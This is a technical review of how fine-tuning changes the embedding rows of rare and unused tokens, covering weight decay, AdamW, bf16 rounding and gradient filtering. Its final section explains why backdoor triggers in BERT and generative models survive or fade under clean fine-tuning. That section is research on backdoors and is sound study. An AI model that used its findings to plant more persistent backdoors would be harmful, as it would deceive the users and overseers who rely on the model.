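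The researchers traced this in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which has seven Mamba layers before its first attention layer. One token's input row had a length of 6.6 × 10⁻³⁶. After the Mamba layers, the vector at its position had a length of 0.0085, and the attention layer raised it to 7.1. The gradient for the input row reached 2.1 × 10³⁵. When they set the first layer's gate to the values it has for the word "the", the gradient fell to 6.7, which is strong evidence that the closed gate causes the growth.

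This one gradient then makes standard training software lose the whole batch. To prevent unusually large steps, the software scales down the whole gradient if its length is too large. It computes the length by squaring every entry, and the square of any entry above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ is too large for a 32-bit number, so it records the length as infinite. Dividing by infinity makes every gradient in the batch zero, and training continues without an error message.

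The near-zero row gets no update either, so it causes the same overflow the next time its token occurs. Near-zero rows are therefore an exception to the rule that a token's input row moves when the token occurs. When Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text for 1,000 steps, 22.5% of batches contained a near-zero token and 19.8% of all steps lost their gradients. In a 300-step test, all 29 near-zero rows whose tokens occurred kept their original length.

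The remedy is to limit the embedding gradients separately from the other gradients and to compute their length in 64-bit numbers. With this change, each affected row recovered from the overflow at its first occurrence, and the model's perplexity on Telugu text after 1,000 steps fell from 13.44 to 13.04. Fine-tuning using LoRA with frozen embeddings avoids the problem because the software never computes the embedding gradients.

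### Why OLMo 2 exempts its embeddings

Developers can prevent near-zero rows by switching off weight decay for the embedding matrix. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model family, did this for a different reason. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that decay made token embeddings in general too small, and small embeddings make the gradients in early layers larger. Normalisation removes differences in vector length before the next layer, so the same absolute change turns a short vector further than a long one. Halving a vector's length doubles the gradient through the normalisation.

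In the developers' comparison, decay gradually shortened the embeddings while the total gradient grew. Sudden spikes were also more common with decay. The spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from a recent average, was 0.16 with decay and 0.092 without. The developers exempted the embeddings from decay because the other remedies they tried slowed learning.

The finished OLMo 2 also normalises the outputs of its layers instead of their inputs. Its first attention layer therefore receives the input rows unnormalised, and a shortened row contributes less to the average that attention computes.

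OLMoE came from the same organisation, but its developers applied weight decay to every weight, including the embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that decaying the embeddings improved performance only slightly, and that they did it for simplicity. Overall performance is a poor test for rare tokens, because a benchmark that never uses a token cannot show that its row has decayed to near zero. The survey by Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows in OLMoE but none in the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models it covered.

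### Decay together with the softmax push

In a tied model, the gradient from the output layer counteracts decay. Adam enlarges small gradients, so even a very weak one can stop the shrinkage. With a λ of 0.1 and the usual epsilon, a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ balances decay for an entry of 0.03, while plain SGD would need 0.003. This helps explain why the survey found no near-zero rows in tied models. However, the gradient maintains the row's length without preserving its direction, and it is similar for all absent tokens.

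Suppose two tokens absent from the fine-tuning data have the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3). At every step, weight decay multiplies both rows by 0.9, and the push adds (−0.1, 0) to both. This decay is much stronger than in practice.

| Step | First row | Second row | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30) | (0.50, −0.30) | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 10 | (−0.48, 0.10) | (−0.48, −0.10) | 0.21 | 0.91 |
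| 20 | (−0.82, 0.04) | (−0.82, −0.04) | 0.07 | 0.996 |

Weight decay gradually removes the differences between the rows, while the gradient keeps restoring the component they share. In an untied model, this can happen to the output rows of absent tokens, but their input rows receive no gradient and only shrink without changing direction.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved a version of this for SGD without assuming that the pushes are identical. Their Lemma 4.1 concerns two tokens that are never the correct answer and hidden states no longer than r. If p is the highest probability that the model gives either token at any position in the batch, then

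new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + η × r² × p) × old distance

where η is the learning rate. The output rows are guaranteed to move closer together whenever r² × p is smaller than λ.

The proof follows the difference D between the two rows:

1. Decay multiplies D by 1 − ηλ.
2. The softmax push changes D by −η times the average of (difference between the two probabilities) × h, where h is the hidden state. If both tokens have the same probability everywhere, D does not change in this step.
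3. The probabilities differ only because the two scores differ, and the difference between the scores is the product of h and D. By the mean value theorem, the difference between the probabilities equals q × (h · D), where q lies between the two probabilities.
4. The push therefore changes D by at most η × r² × p times its length. Adding this to the effect of decay gives the limit.

The token with the higher probability gets the stronger push away from the hidden state, which tends to reduce the difference between the two rows. At small learning rates, the push brings the rows closer or leaves their distance unchanged. The fourth step assumes the worst case, in which the push moves the rows apart, so the condition in the lemma is sufficient but not necessary.

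In a fine-tune, the lemma guarantees only a slow decrease in the distance, about 0.02% over the reference run. If the hidden state has 2,048 entries of size 1, r² is 2,048. For an absent token whose probability never exceeds 10⁻⁷, r² × p is then at most about 0.0002, well below a λ of 0.01. A single position where the token's probability is 0.001 would raise r² × p to about 2, and the guarantee would no longer hold for that batch.

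### Unseen tokens under AdamW

The lemma does not cover AdamW, so Lazić and colleagues tested AdamW experimentally. They trained small tied transformers from scratch to solve logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" and kept 100 vocabulary tokens out of the training data. The rows of these tokens became much more similar to each other than the rows of tokens that appeared in the data did. The effect was greatest when the model normalised its final hidden states. Stronger weight decay increased the effect, but it also appeared with λ set to zero.

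Decay was probably not the main cause in most of their runs. The main puzzle experiments ran for 50,000 steps with a λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so decay alone would have reduced the distance between two rows by no more than 0.5%. The shared push from the output layer, enlarged by Adam, is a better explanation.

The similarity made the tokens hard to tell apart. The model could handle one unseen symbol when it had a mechanism to help it copy symbols from the puzzle and enough variety in its training data, but it failed when all the symbols were unseen. Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values, or resetting them every 100 steps, let models handle puzzles made entirely of unseen symbols, provided they had either enough variety in the data or the copying mechanism. These interventions also stop the model from learning never to write the unseen tokens, so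 they do not isolate the effect of similar rows.

### Unused and rare tokens in Gemma 3

Google's Gemma 3 models are tied, and their vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 left unused for later developers. Lazić and colleagues compared the rows of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens, before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group.

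| Model | Unused, before | Unused, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rows of unused tokens are far more alike than ordinary rows, especially in the smallest model. They became slightly less alike during instruction tuning, so tuning did not continue their convergence. This happened even though the tokens' purpose suggests that they were absent from the tuning data too. Weight decay alone cannot have caused the change, because shrinking all the rows by the same factor leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

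For rare tokens, the evidence points the other way but is weaker. In the 1B, 4B and 12B models, instruction tuning concentrated more of the embedding matrix in its two strongest directions, which suggests that some rows became more similar. In the 27B model, only the strongest direction's share grew. The tokens that became more alike in the 1B model were often HTML tags and pieces of non-Latin scripts. For example, the similarity between one closing HTML tag and a string of closing punctuation rose from −0.044 to 0.273. Lazić and colleagues suspect that such tokens were rare or absent in the tuning data, but they could not check this, and they doubt that the change does much harm.

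They also fine-tuned the instruction-tuned 1B model on logic puzzles with 80 symbols. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, and it needed about 5,000 when they were unused tokens. The unused tokens may have taken longer because their rows started out similar, but the adjectives and letters also benefited from extensive pretraining. Giving the unused tokens new, clearly different rows before fine-tuning would separate the two explanations.

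## When is an update too small to be stored?

A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a very small update can leave the stored number unchanged. In bf16, a 16-bit format with about three significant digits, a typical embedding entry does not change even when Adam takes a full step at the reference run's learning rate. A row that gets a gradient at every step can therefore be almost unchanged after fine-tuning, as if it had never received one. This depends mainly on whether the training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

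### How bf16 rounds a step away

A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore doubles at each power of two. Around 0.03 the gap is 0.000122, and the closest available values are 0.02991, 0.03003 and 0.03015.

Suppose an entry is 0.03003 and Adam adds a full step of 0.00002. The exact result is 0.03005, but the software rounds it to the nearest available value, which is still 0.03003. To reach the next value, a step would have to be larger than 0.000061, half the gap between the two values. Because the software rounds after every step, the entry is still 0.03003 after a thousand such steps in the same direction.

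Smaller entries have smaller gaps, and some of them do move:

| Size of the entry | Gap between values | Smallest step that registers | Does 0.00002 register? | Does 0.00001 register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0313 to 0.0625 | 0.000244 | 0.000122 | no | no |
| 0.0156 to 0.0313 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 | no | no |
| 0.0078 to 0.0156 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | no | no |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 0.000031 | 0.000015 | yes | no |
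| 0.0020 to 0.0039 | 0.000015 | 0.000008 | yes | yes |

Rounding always discards a step smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights it discards steps of up to 1/256 of the weight (Singh, 2026, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*).

Adam's steps are sometimes larger than the learning rate. If a token occurs only once, near the end of the reference run with β₂ = 0.999, its first step is about 2.5 times the learning rate, or 0.00005, which is too small to change an entry of 0.03. If the token occurs in two consecutive batches with the same gradient, the second step is 3.4 times the learning rate, or 0.000068, and the entry moves to the next value that can be stored. With β₂ = 0.95, no sequence of gradients can produce a step above 1.17 times the learning rate, so the entry cannot change.

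Decoupled weight decay has no effect on ordinary weights under these conditions. In the reference run it removes a five-millionth of the weight per step, far less than 1/512. The near-zero rows described in the previous section could therefore form only because pretraining kept its weights in a finer format.

### What a 32-bit copy changes

The usual remedy is to compute in bf16 but add the updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights (the master copy). Near 0.03, neighbouring 32-bit values are only about 0.000000002 apart, so steps of 0.00002 accumulate. After three steps the total is 0.00006, still too small to change the bf16 value, but the fourth step brings it to 0.00008 and the bf16 value changes. If all 1,000 steps have the same sign, the entry moves by 0.02, about 164 times the gap between neighbouring bf16 values near 0.03.

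In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured how often a single training step changes a weight's bf16 value. They used five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of weights kept the same bf16 value, although about 99% of the gradients were non-zero. If training keeps a higher-precision master copy of the weights, these small updates accumulate there until they change the bf16 value. For an entry of 0.03, this takes about 20 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction.

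Developers can leave out the master copy without noticing. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) describes a common setup in which someone loads a model in bf16 and then turns on the trainer's mixed-precision option, but the optimiser still updates the bf16 weights directly. Singh examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning robot models and found that nine had a default or documented recipe without a master copy, although five of those nine trained only small adapters, at learning rates high enough for full-sized steps to change the stored weights.

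Fine-tuning without a 32-bit copy of the weights can make a model perform much worse. Singh fine-tuned a robot model called π0.5 at a learning rate of 0.0000025, a tenth of the default. The model completed 5.1% of its test tasks when most weights were kept only in bf16, and 80.9% with a 32-bit copy. At the default rate, the figures were 89.0% and 97.7%. The training loss fell in all of these runs, so it was little help in detecting the problem.

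Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result correct. A step of 0.00002 from 0.03003 would reach the next storable value about one time in six. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) explain in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that this removes the systematic loss of small updates.

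### A tool-call token whose row stayed put

Santillana provides the most detailed measurement of a tied embedding matrix during fine-tuning. The model, which has 1.1 billion weights, was supposed to call software tools by writing a special token followed by a structured command. Before fine-tuning, it gave this token an average probability of about 0.0009 at the start of answers that needed a tool, and it wrote no valid calls in six attempts.

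After 2,202 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the probability was at least 0.996. On eight new prompts, the model chose the right tool for all seven that needed one and made no call for the eighth. In a larger test, it passed 53.6% of 238 prompts about names and addresses that were not in the training data.

The tool-call token did appear in the data, since the training mixture included 2,801 tool examples. Its row got gradients both when the token was in the input and when it was the correct next token, yet the row barely changed. The last column of the table converts each cosine similarity into the approximate size of the change.

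| Part of the model | Entries bit-identical after training | Cosine similarity, before and after | Change relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call token's row | not reported | 0.999996 | 0.3% |
| 20 ordinary rows, average | not reported | 0.999968 | 0.8% |
| Whole embedding matrix | 97.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Attention matrices, layers 20 and 21 | 93.6–94.1% | 0.99988–0.99992 | 1.3–1.5% |
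| Two attention matrices, layer 0 | about 85% | 0.99978–0.99981 | 2% |

Although 97.7% of the matrix's entries were unchanged, 99.87% of its rows (all but about 43 of 32,768) contained at least one changed entry. Santillana argues that missing gradients therefore cannot explain the unchanged entries, as one would expect in a tied model. The count does not distinguish absent tokens from present ones, but it fits the prediction that Adam changes the embeddings of both.

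Santillana attributes the unchanged entries to rounding, but the paper's thresholds are half the correct values. For the median entry of 0.0359, it gives a gap of 0.000122 between adjacent representable numbers and a threshold of 0.000061, but those figures apply to numbers just below 0.03125. At 0.0359, the gap is 0.000244 and the threshold is 0.000122, which is 12 times the learning rate instead of six. For an entry of 0.0032, the correct threshold is 0.0000076, so a full step still changes the entry.

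The paper is therefore right that only small entries, not typical ones, could change. At this learning rate, a full step can change only entries below 0.0039 in magnitude. Since 5% of the matrix's entries are below 0.0032, roughly 6% should be small enough to change, but only 2.3% did, by about 0.0004 on average.

These figures also suggest that the run had no master copy. With one, 2,202 steps of 0.00001 would typically have moved an entry by about 0.0005, even if their signs had been random. That is about two gaps at the median size, so most entries would have changed.

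The model learned to write the token through changes in its other layers, a result that is also relevant to hidden behaviours. Santillana notes that this run did not compare frozen and trainable embeddings. It shows that the model could learn to write the token without changing the token's embedding row, but the embeddings might have contributed at a higher learning rate.

### Which studies of unchanged weights included embeddings?

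In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted unchanged weights across whole models by comparing released models before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They suggested that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights because its training text is close to what the model already writes.

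Part of this result came from their test, which treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test equivalent to bit-for-bit equality and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate made most of the unchanged weights change, so zero gradients could not have been the main reason they had stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues do not attribute the whole pattern to rounding, because the same weights tended to change in separate runs on different data.

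In controlled experiments, the share of weights that never changed depended on the learning rate and the storage format. Shiromani trained a model of 0.5 billion weights without a master copy at three learning rates. The share was 99% at a rate of 0.0000005, about 90% at 0.000005, and 36% to 46% at 0.00005. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that 77% to 98% of weights never changed when they were stored in bf16, compared with at most 0.001% when they were stored in 32 bits.

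Few of these studies reveal anything specific about embeddings:

| Study | Type of training | Unchanged weights | Treatment of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santillana | supervised | 97.7% of the embedding matrix | measured separately |
| Shiromani, 7 billion weights, master copy | supervised and preference | 4.3–4.5% | unchanged weights attributed to unused rows |
| Singh, π0.5, most weights only in bf16 | supervised, robot data | 96.7–99.8% per measured step | included, with a second count that leaves them out |
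| Miahi and Belilovsky | reinforcement | about 99% per step | part of the total |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | reinforcement and preference | 68.5–96% | part of the total |
| Zhu and colleagues | reinforcement | 36–92% | part of the total |
| Altaf, bf16 weights | supervised | 77–98% | left out of the main measurements |

Chen, Villar and Hayou kept the embeddings frozen, even when they trained every transformer layer.

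Shiromani's larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, is the most useful case for absent tokens. It was trained with a master copy, so rounding during training no longer hides ordinary updates, and the weights that remain unchanged are mostly ones that got no gradient. Its input and output embeddings are untied, and the input matrix has 152,064 rows of 3,584 entries each. If the unchanged 4.5% of the model's 7.6 billion weights were all in the input matrix, they would fill about 95,000 rows, or 63% of it. This is a plausible number of absent tokens for 600 steps with eight examples each. The unchanged share was the same at two learning rates a factor of ten apart, which is expected if these rows got no gradient and weight decay did not act on them.

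Singh's π0.5 measurements show that a count of unchanged weights is much less informative without a master copy. Singh notes that most rows of the token embedding "get no gradient", but leaving the embedding out lowers the smallest unchanged share only from 96.7% to 95.8%, because rounding alone had kept nearly all the other weights unchanged too.

Comparing released models can also miss small updates, because developers often round the weights to bf16 when they publish them. An entry of 0.03 can therefore change by up to 0.00006 during training and still look unchanged in the published file. Shiromani repeated the preference training of a released OLMo 2 model with a master copy and then rounded the result. About 48% of the weights were identical to their starting values, the same share as in the official release.

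### Gradients that the software skips

Some software sets the smallest output gradients to exactly zero before they reach the optimiser. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) introduced Cut Cross-Entropy, which computes the next-token loss with far less memory. Ordinary software stores a score for every vocabulary token at every position, which takes 24 gigabytes for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights on a batch of 8,192 tokens. Cut Cross-Entropy reduces this to about one megabyte by computing the scores in small blocks and discarding them.

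The method recomputes the scores to calculate gradients, and it saves time through gradient filtering. Each block of scores covers a group of tokens and a group of positions. If every probability in a block is below 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, the software skips the block, and its tokens get no gradient from those positions. The method sorts the vocabulary by average score so that more blocks can be skipped.

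In the models that Wijmans and colleagues examined, fewer than 0.02% of probabilities passed this threshold, and the probability typically fell below it by about the 50th most likely token. An absent token with a probability of 0.0000001 gets a gradient only when a much more probable token shares its block, which the sorting makes less likely. Its output row may therefore get no gradient in most or all batches.

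The justification for skipping these terms, that bf16 would lose them anyway, holds when the software adds them to much larger terms, as it does when computing the gradient for the hidden state. It doesn't hold for an absent token's own row, because every term there is tiny, leaving no large term for rounding to lose them against, and bf16 can represent numbers far smaller than 0.0000001. Skipping the terms in that row matters with Adam, which can turn a steady gradient of 0.0000001 into nearly full steps.

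Wijmans and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a set of instructions, with and without their method. The training losses were almost indistinguishable over five runs each. This is good evidence that filtering does not harm ordinary fine-tuning, but training loss does not measure changes to the rows of tokens that never occur in the data.

In pretraining, the method made predictions on new text worse. Wijmans and colleagues traced this partly to filtering, which left tokens that were rare or absent in the training data without a gradient, and partly to rounding errors when the software added up gradients. Another version turns off filtering for the output matrix and adds up gradients more precisely. It matched the ordinary loss computation but took 313 milliseconds per batch, compared with 145 for the method's standard version.

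The standard version in the paper filters the gradients of the output matrix. Defaults can change between releases, so developers can find out whether absent rows get a gradient by checking this setting in their installed version.

### When is a tied row frozen in practice?

Whether an update is too small to be stored depends on the storage format, the optimiser and the token's probability. The table is for an entry of 0.03 in an absent token's row, with the reference run's learning rate, a hidden-state entry of 1 and no weight decay.

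| Weights stored in | Optimiser | Does the entry move? |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 only | SGD | no, at any probability |
| bf16 only | Adam | no, unless a step exceeds three learning rates |
| 32-bit master copy | SGD | only if the average probability is above about 0.00005 |
| 32-bit master copy | Adam | yes, if the average probability is above about 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 32-bit master copy | Adam with gradient filtering | only after a batch in which the software does not skip the token's block |

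Under plain SGD, most rows for absent tokens stay unchanged even in 32-bit storage. A token with a probability of 0.0000001 gets steps of 0.000000000002, about 500 times too small to change a 32-bit entry of 0.03. The total movement of 0.000000002 calculated earlier for exact arithmetic would therefore not occur.

With Adam and a master copy, rounding does not stop the row from changing. Filtering can, but only until the token's block passes the threshold in one batch. For a token with an average probability of 0.0000001, one such batch late in the reference run with β₂ = 0.999 would move each entry by at most about seven times the learning rate, because epsilon shrinks Adam's update when the gradient is this small.

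When the weights are kept only in bf16, most entries in a tied row are frozen. In the reference run, entries below 0.0078 in magnitude can still move, but they stop if they reach that size. If the entries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, about a fifth are small enough to move. Pushing them all as far as they can go in one direction would change the row by about 14% of its length. Santillana measured changes below 1%, at half the learning rate and on a matrix with fewer small entries.

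## Does a hidden behaviour survive because its trigger's row is untouched?

An untouched row can help a hidden behaviour survive fine-tuning, but does not guarantee it. The row determines only the vector that enters the network when the model reads the trigger. Fine-tuning still changes the layers that turn this vector into the payload, even if the data never contain the trigger. In experiments, some triggers lost much of their effect although their rows probably received no gradient. Others kept working even though the clean data contained them tens of thousands of times.

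### The argument and its first results

Kurita and colleagues expected backdoors with rare triggers to be more resilient, because fine-tuning gives a rare trigger's embedding almost no gradient.

The claim about gradients holds for their BERT classifiers, which do not score the vocabulary. The claim about resilience also requires the rest of the network to keep responding to the row as it did before fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues warned that fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor, and they treated the trigger's rarity as one of several sources of resilience.

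Kurita and colleagues measured survival by inserting triggers into texts and counting how often the fine-tuned classifier switched to the attacker's label. With their most persistent backdoor, it switched for 100% of negative film reviews and toxic posts, but only 58% of spam emails. In classifiers without a backdoor, the figures were 4% for reviews, 7% for toxic posts and 0.4% for spam. They suspected that the backdoor worked less often on spam because spam emails contain such strong signs of being spam, which suggests that the rest of the text can outweigh the trigger.

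They also varied the fine-tuning settings for the film reviews:

| Fine-tuning settings | Negative reviews switched to positive |
|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.00002, batches of 32 | 100% |
| The same with a weight decay of 0.00001 | 100% |
| The same with SGD instead of Adam | 100% |
| The same with batches of 8 | 99.7% |
| The same with a learning rate of 0.00005 | 65.0% |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 8 | 63.1% |

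The drop at the higher learning rate is hard to explain by the triggers' embedding rows. A gradient of zero stays zero at any learning rate, whereas a higher rate moves the other layers further. The triggers were rare, not provably absent from the fine-tuning data, so a few occurrences may have contributed. But the result fits a simpler explanation, that backdoors often persist because ordinary fine-tuning changes every part of a model only slightly.

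### How the response to an unmoved row changes

For a single linear layer trained with SGD, we can calculate exactly how fine-tuning on other inputs changes the response to a trigger. The layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. Each training input xₙ changes the matrix by

change of W = xₙᵀ eₙ

The error signal eₙ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. The product xₙᵀ eₙ is a matrix that contains every entry of xₙ multiplied by every entry of eₙ. If W₀ is the matrix before fine-tuning and q is the vector that the trigger sends into the layer, the output after N training inputs is

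q W = q W₀ + (q · x₁) e₁ + (q · x₂) e₂ + … + (q · x_N) e_N

The change in the response to the trigger is therefore a sum of error signals, each weighted by the overlap q · xₙ between the trigger's vector and a training input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie et al., 2022) proves this equivalence for linear layers in general. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) restates the theorem and says that such a layer retains all its training inputs. Clean fine-tuning therefore leaves in place the terms that an attacker's backdoor training added to the layer, and can only add others that cancel them.

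Suppose the layer has a single output, which scores the payload, and its weights start at (3, 3). One trigger produces the input vector (0.1, 1) and another produces (1, 0.1), so both score 3.3. The fine-tuning data contain neither trigger, only an ordinary input (1, 0), which scores 3 but should score 0. SGD lowers that score to 0, by which point the error signals add up to −3 and the weights are (0, 3).

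| Trigger's vector | Score before | Overlap with the ordinary input | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | 3.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 3.0 |
| (1, 0.1) | 3.3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.3 |

Neither vector moved, yet one trigger kept nine tenths of its effect and the other lost nine tenths.

A large overlap matters only if the error signals are large too. A backdoored model that already handles clean text well produces small errors on it, so fine-tuning on clean text may barely change the backdoor. Small overlaps can also add up. If the error signals are equal, a thousand inputs with an overlap of 0.02 change the response as much as 20 inputs with an overlap of 1.

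An overlap can also be negative, in which case clean training may strengthen the payload. In the untied toy model, the input rows feed only into the output matrix. The row of "ledger", (−1.0, −1.0), has an overlap of 0 with the row of "blue" and of −1 with the rows of "red" and "green". At the first step, training on predictions after "blue" therefore does not change the scores after "ledger", while training on a prediction after "red" or "green" pushes them in the opposite direction from the scores after that token. One step of SGD on the batch "red green blue red green", with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the probability of the payload after "ledger" from 0.674 to 0.675.

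The formula is exact only for SGD without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the older terms, including the attacker's. Adam changes the overlaps. For example, a training input of (3, 1) and a trigger vector of (1, −3) have an overlap of 0, so SGD would leave the response to the trigger unchanged. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient, which has the same effect as replacing the training input with (1, 1). The overlap is then −2, and the response changes.

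### Attention and later layers

In a real network, the trigger's input row determines only the first layer's input. Every later layer receives a vector that the earlier layers computed, and fine-tuning changes those layers. The vector q in the formula therefore changes during training even if the row stays fixed.

The overlaps also tend to grow after the first layer. Two unrelated input rows with 2,048 random entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Hidden states share a large common component, so even vectors with opposite distinctive parts, such as (3, 1) and (3, −1), have an overlap of 8 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. So fine-tuning on ordinary text can change the later stages of a backdoor more easily than the earliest one.

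Because of attention, the trigger's effect also depends on the surrounding text. The model computes how much one position draws on another from an attention score, the dot product of a query vector from the first position and a key vector from the second. If a later word has the query (2, 0) and the trigger has the key (2, 0), the score is 4. If fine-tuning changes the word's query to (1, 1), the score falls to 2, even though the trigger's row and key have not changed. This can happen without the trigger appearing in the fine-tuning data, because ordinary text directly trains the queries of ordinary words.

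Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, examined attention in a backdoored BERT. BERT places a special marker at the start of each text and classifies the text by the marker's final vector. In one example, where the trigger was "uw", the marker attended strongly to the trigger's first token, "u", from the seventh to the twelfth layer, but very little in a clean BERT. In the first three layers, "u" attended to the trigger's second token. The backdoor needed both tokens, and inserting "u" alone never produced the payload, however often it appeared. The behaviour depended on a series of computations across the network, and a change to any of them could have weakened it.

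### Triggers near to and far from the fine-tuning data

If overlap matters, triggers whose embeddings resemble those of tokens in the fine-tuning data should lose more of their effect. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested this on a backdoored BERT in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They linked every token to the 500 tokens with the most similar input embeddings and sorted the vocabulary into four levels. Level 1 held the tokens in the fine-tuning data, level 2 held their neighbours, and levels 3 and 4 were each one link further away. They drew six random tokens from each level as triggers and fine-tuned the model to classify film reviews, toxic posts and spam.

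Triggers from level 1 survived far worse than the rest. On the spam data, their average success rate was below 20%. The average success rate rose with each level, and the results varied less.

The low survival in level 1 is consistent with the untouched-row argument, but it has two possible causes that the experiment cannot separate. When a trigger occurs in clean data, its row moves, and the layers also train on the trigger's own vector, which overlaps fully with itself.

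The comparison among the other three levels is more informative. None of those tokens occurred in the data and the classifier did not score the vocabulary, so their rows received no gradient. The hidden behaviour still survived better when its trigger was farther from the data. Differences in overlap can explain this, but differences in how far the rows moved cannot. The evidence is limited because each level had only six triggers and used different tokens. Tokens far from the data may also have differed in other ways, such as how often they occurred in pretraining.

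### Common words that keep working

Shen and colleagues found that a trigger can survive fine-tuning even when it is common in the clean data. They fine-tuned two backdoored BERT models on 8,000 Amazon reviews. One had nine common words as triggers, and the other had nine words chosen for their relation to sentiment. They then counted how many copies of a trigger they had to insert into a review, on average, to change the classifier's answer. A lower number means a more effective trigger. The table shows selected results.

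| Trigger | Kind of word | Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | common | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| that | common | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| had | common | 2,040 | 2.52 |
| useful | common | 128 | 3.46 |
| great | sentiment | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| best | sentiment | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| bad | sentiment | 931 | 14.8 |
| disappointed | sentiment | 492 | 2.58 |

The most frequent trigger, "the", worked better than "useful", which occurred about 300 times less often. It also did better than the average of 2.40 insertions that nine rare words, such as "solipsism" and "linchpin", needed in a separate model. Fine-tuning most affected the words "great" and "bad", which the classifier needed for its task.

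Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves the model's understanding of a word mostly alone unless the word matters for the task. This is consistent with how gradients accumulate. Positive and negative reviews both contain "the", so the updates to its row from the two labels should largely cancel. "Bad" occurs mainly in negative reviews, so its updates add up. Among the sentiment words, however, the more often a word occurred, the more insertions it needed, within both the positive and the negative group.

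Two details weaken the result for "the". A normal number of occurrences did not set off the payload, so the effective trigger was an unusually large number of copies rather than the word itself. The counts also reflect both how strong each trigger was before fine-tuning and how much of that strength it kept, so a trigger that needed three insertions afterwards may have needed nearly as many before.

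The same study varied the amount of fine-tuning. Over 25 passes through the same 8,000 reviews, the number of insertions needed rose at first and then levelled off for most triggers. With more reviews, the number held steady for most triggers until the dataset reached about 128,000, when some, including the rare word "serendipity", largely stopped working. At 512,000 reviews, none worked. The levelling off fits the overlap formula, because error signals fade once the model has learned its data, while new reviews bring new errors. But a larger dataset is more likely to contain a rare word, so the word's row may have moved too.

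### Where the behaviour is stored

An untouched row can preserve only the part of a backdoor that the row contains. Shen and colleagues measured that part by swapping the embedding matrices of a backdoored BERT and a clean one, then running 200 texts with triggers and 200 without. They compared the vectors that a classifier would use for its prediction.

| Model | Texts with triggers: similarity to the backdoored model | Texts with triggers: similarity to the clean model |
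|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings, backdoored layers | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean layers | −0.02 | 0.97 |

Whether the model showed the hidden behaviour depended entirely on its layers. Replacing the trigger's embedding row with its clean version made no difference, so leaving that row unchanged during fine-tuning could not have preserved anything specific to the backdoor. The layers still need a recognisable vector as input, but the token's ordinary embedding was enough.

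Khilar reached a similar result in generative language models. Khilar froze the embedding matrix in every training run, so the triggers' rows kept their pretrained values, but the models still learned the hidden behaviour. After one further pass of fine-tuning on clean data, the average success rate across 17 models was still 99%. The attacker had written nothing into the triggers' rows, so the fact that they were untouched does not explain why the behaviour survived.

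Khilar's models also stored the behaviour redundantly. Experiments that reset layers to their original weights located the behaviour in roughly the first eight layers, but no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for it. Clean fine-tuning that disrupts one part of such a mechanism may leave enough intact for the trigger to work.

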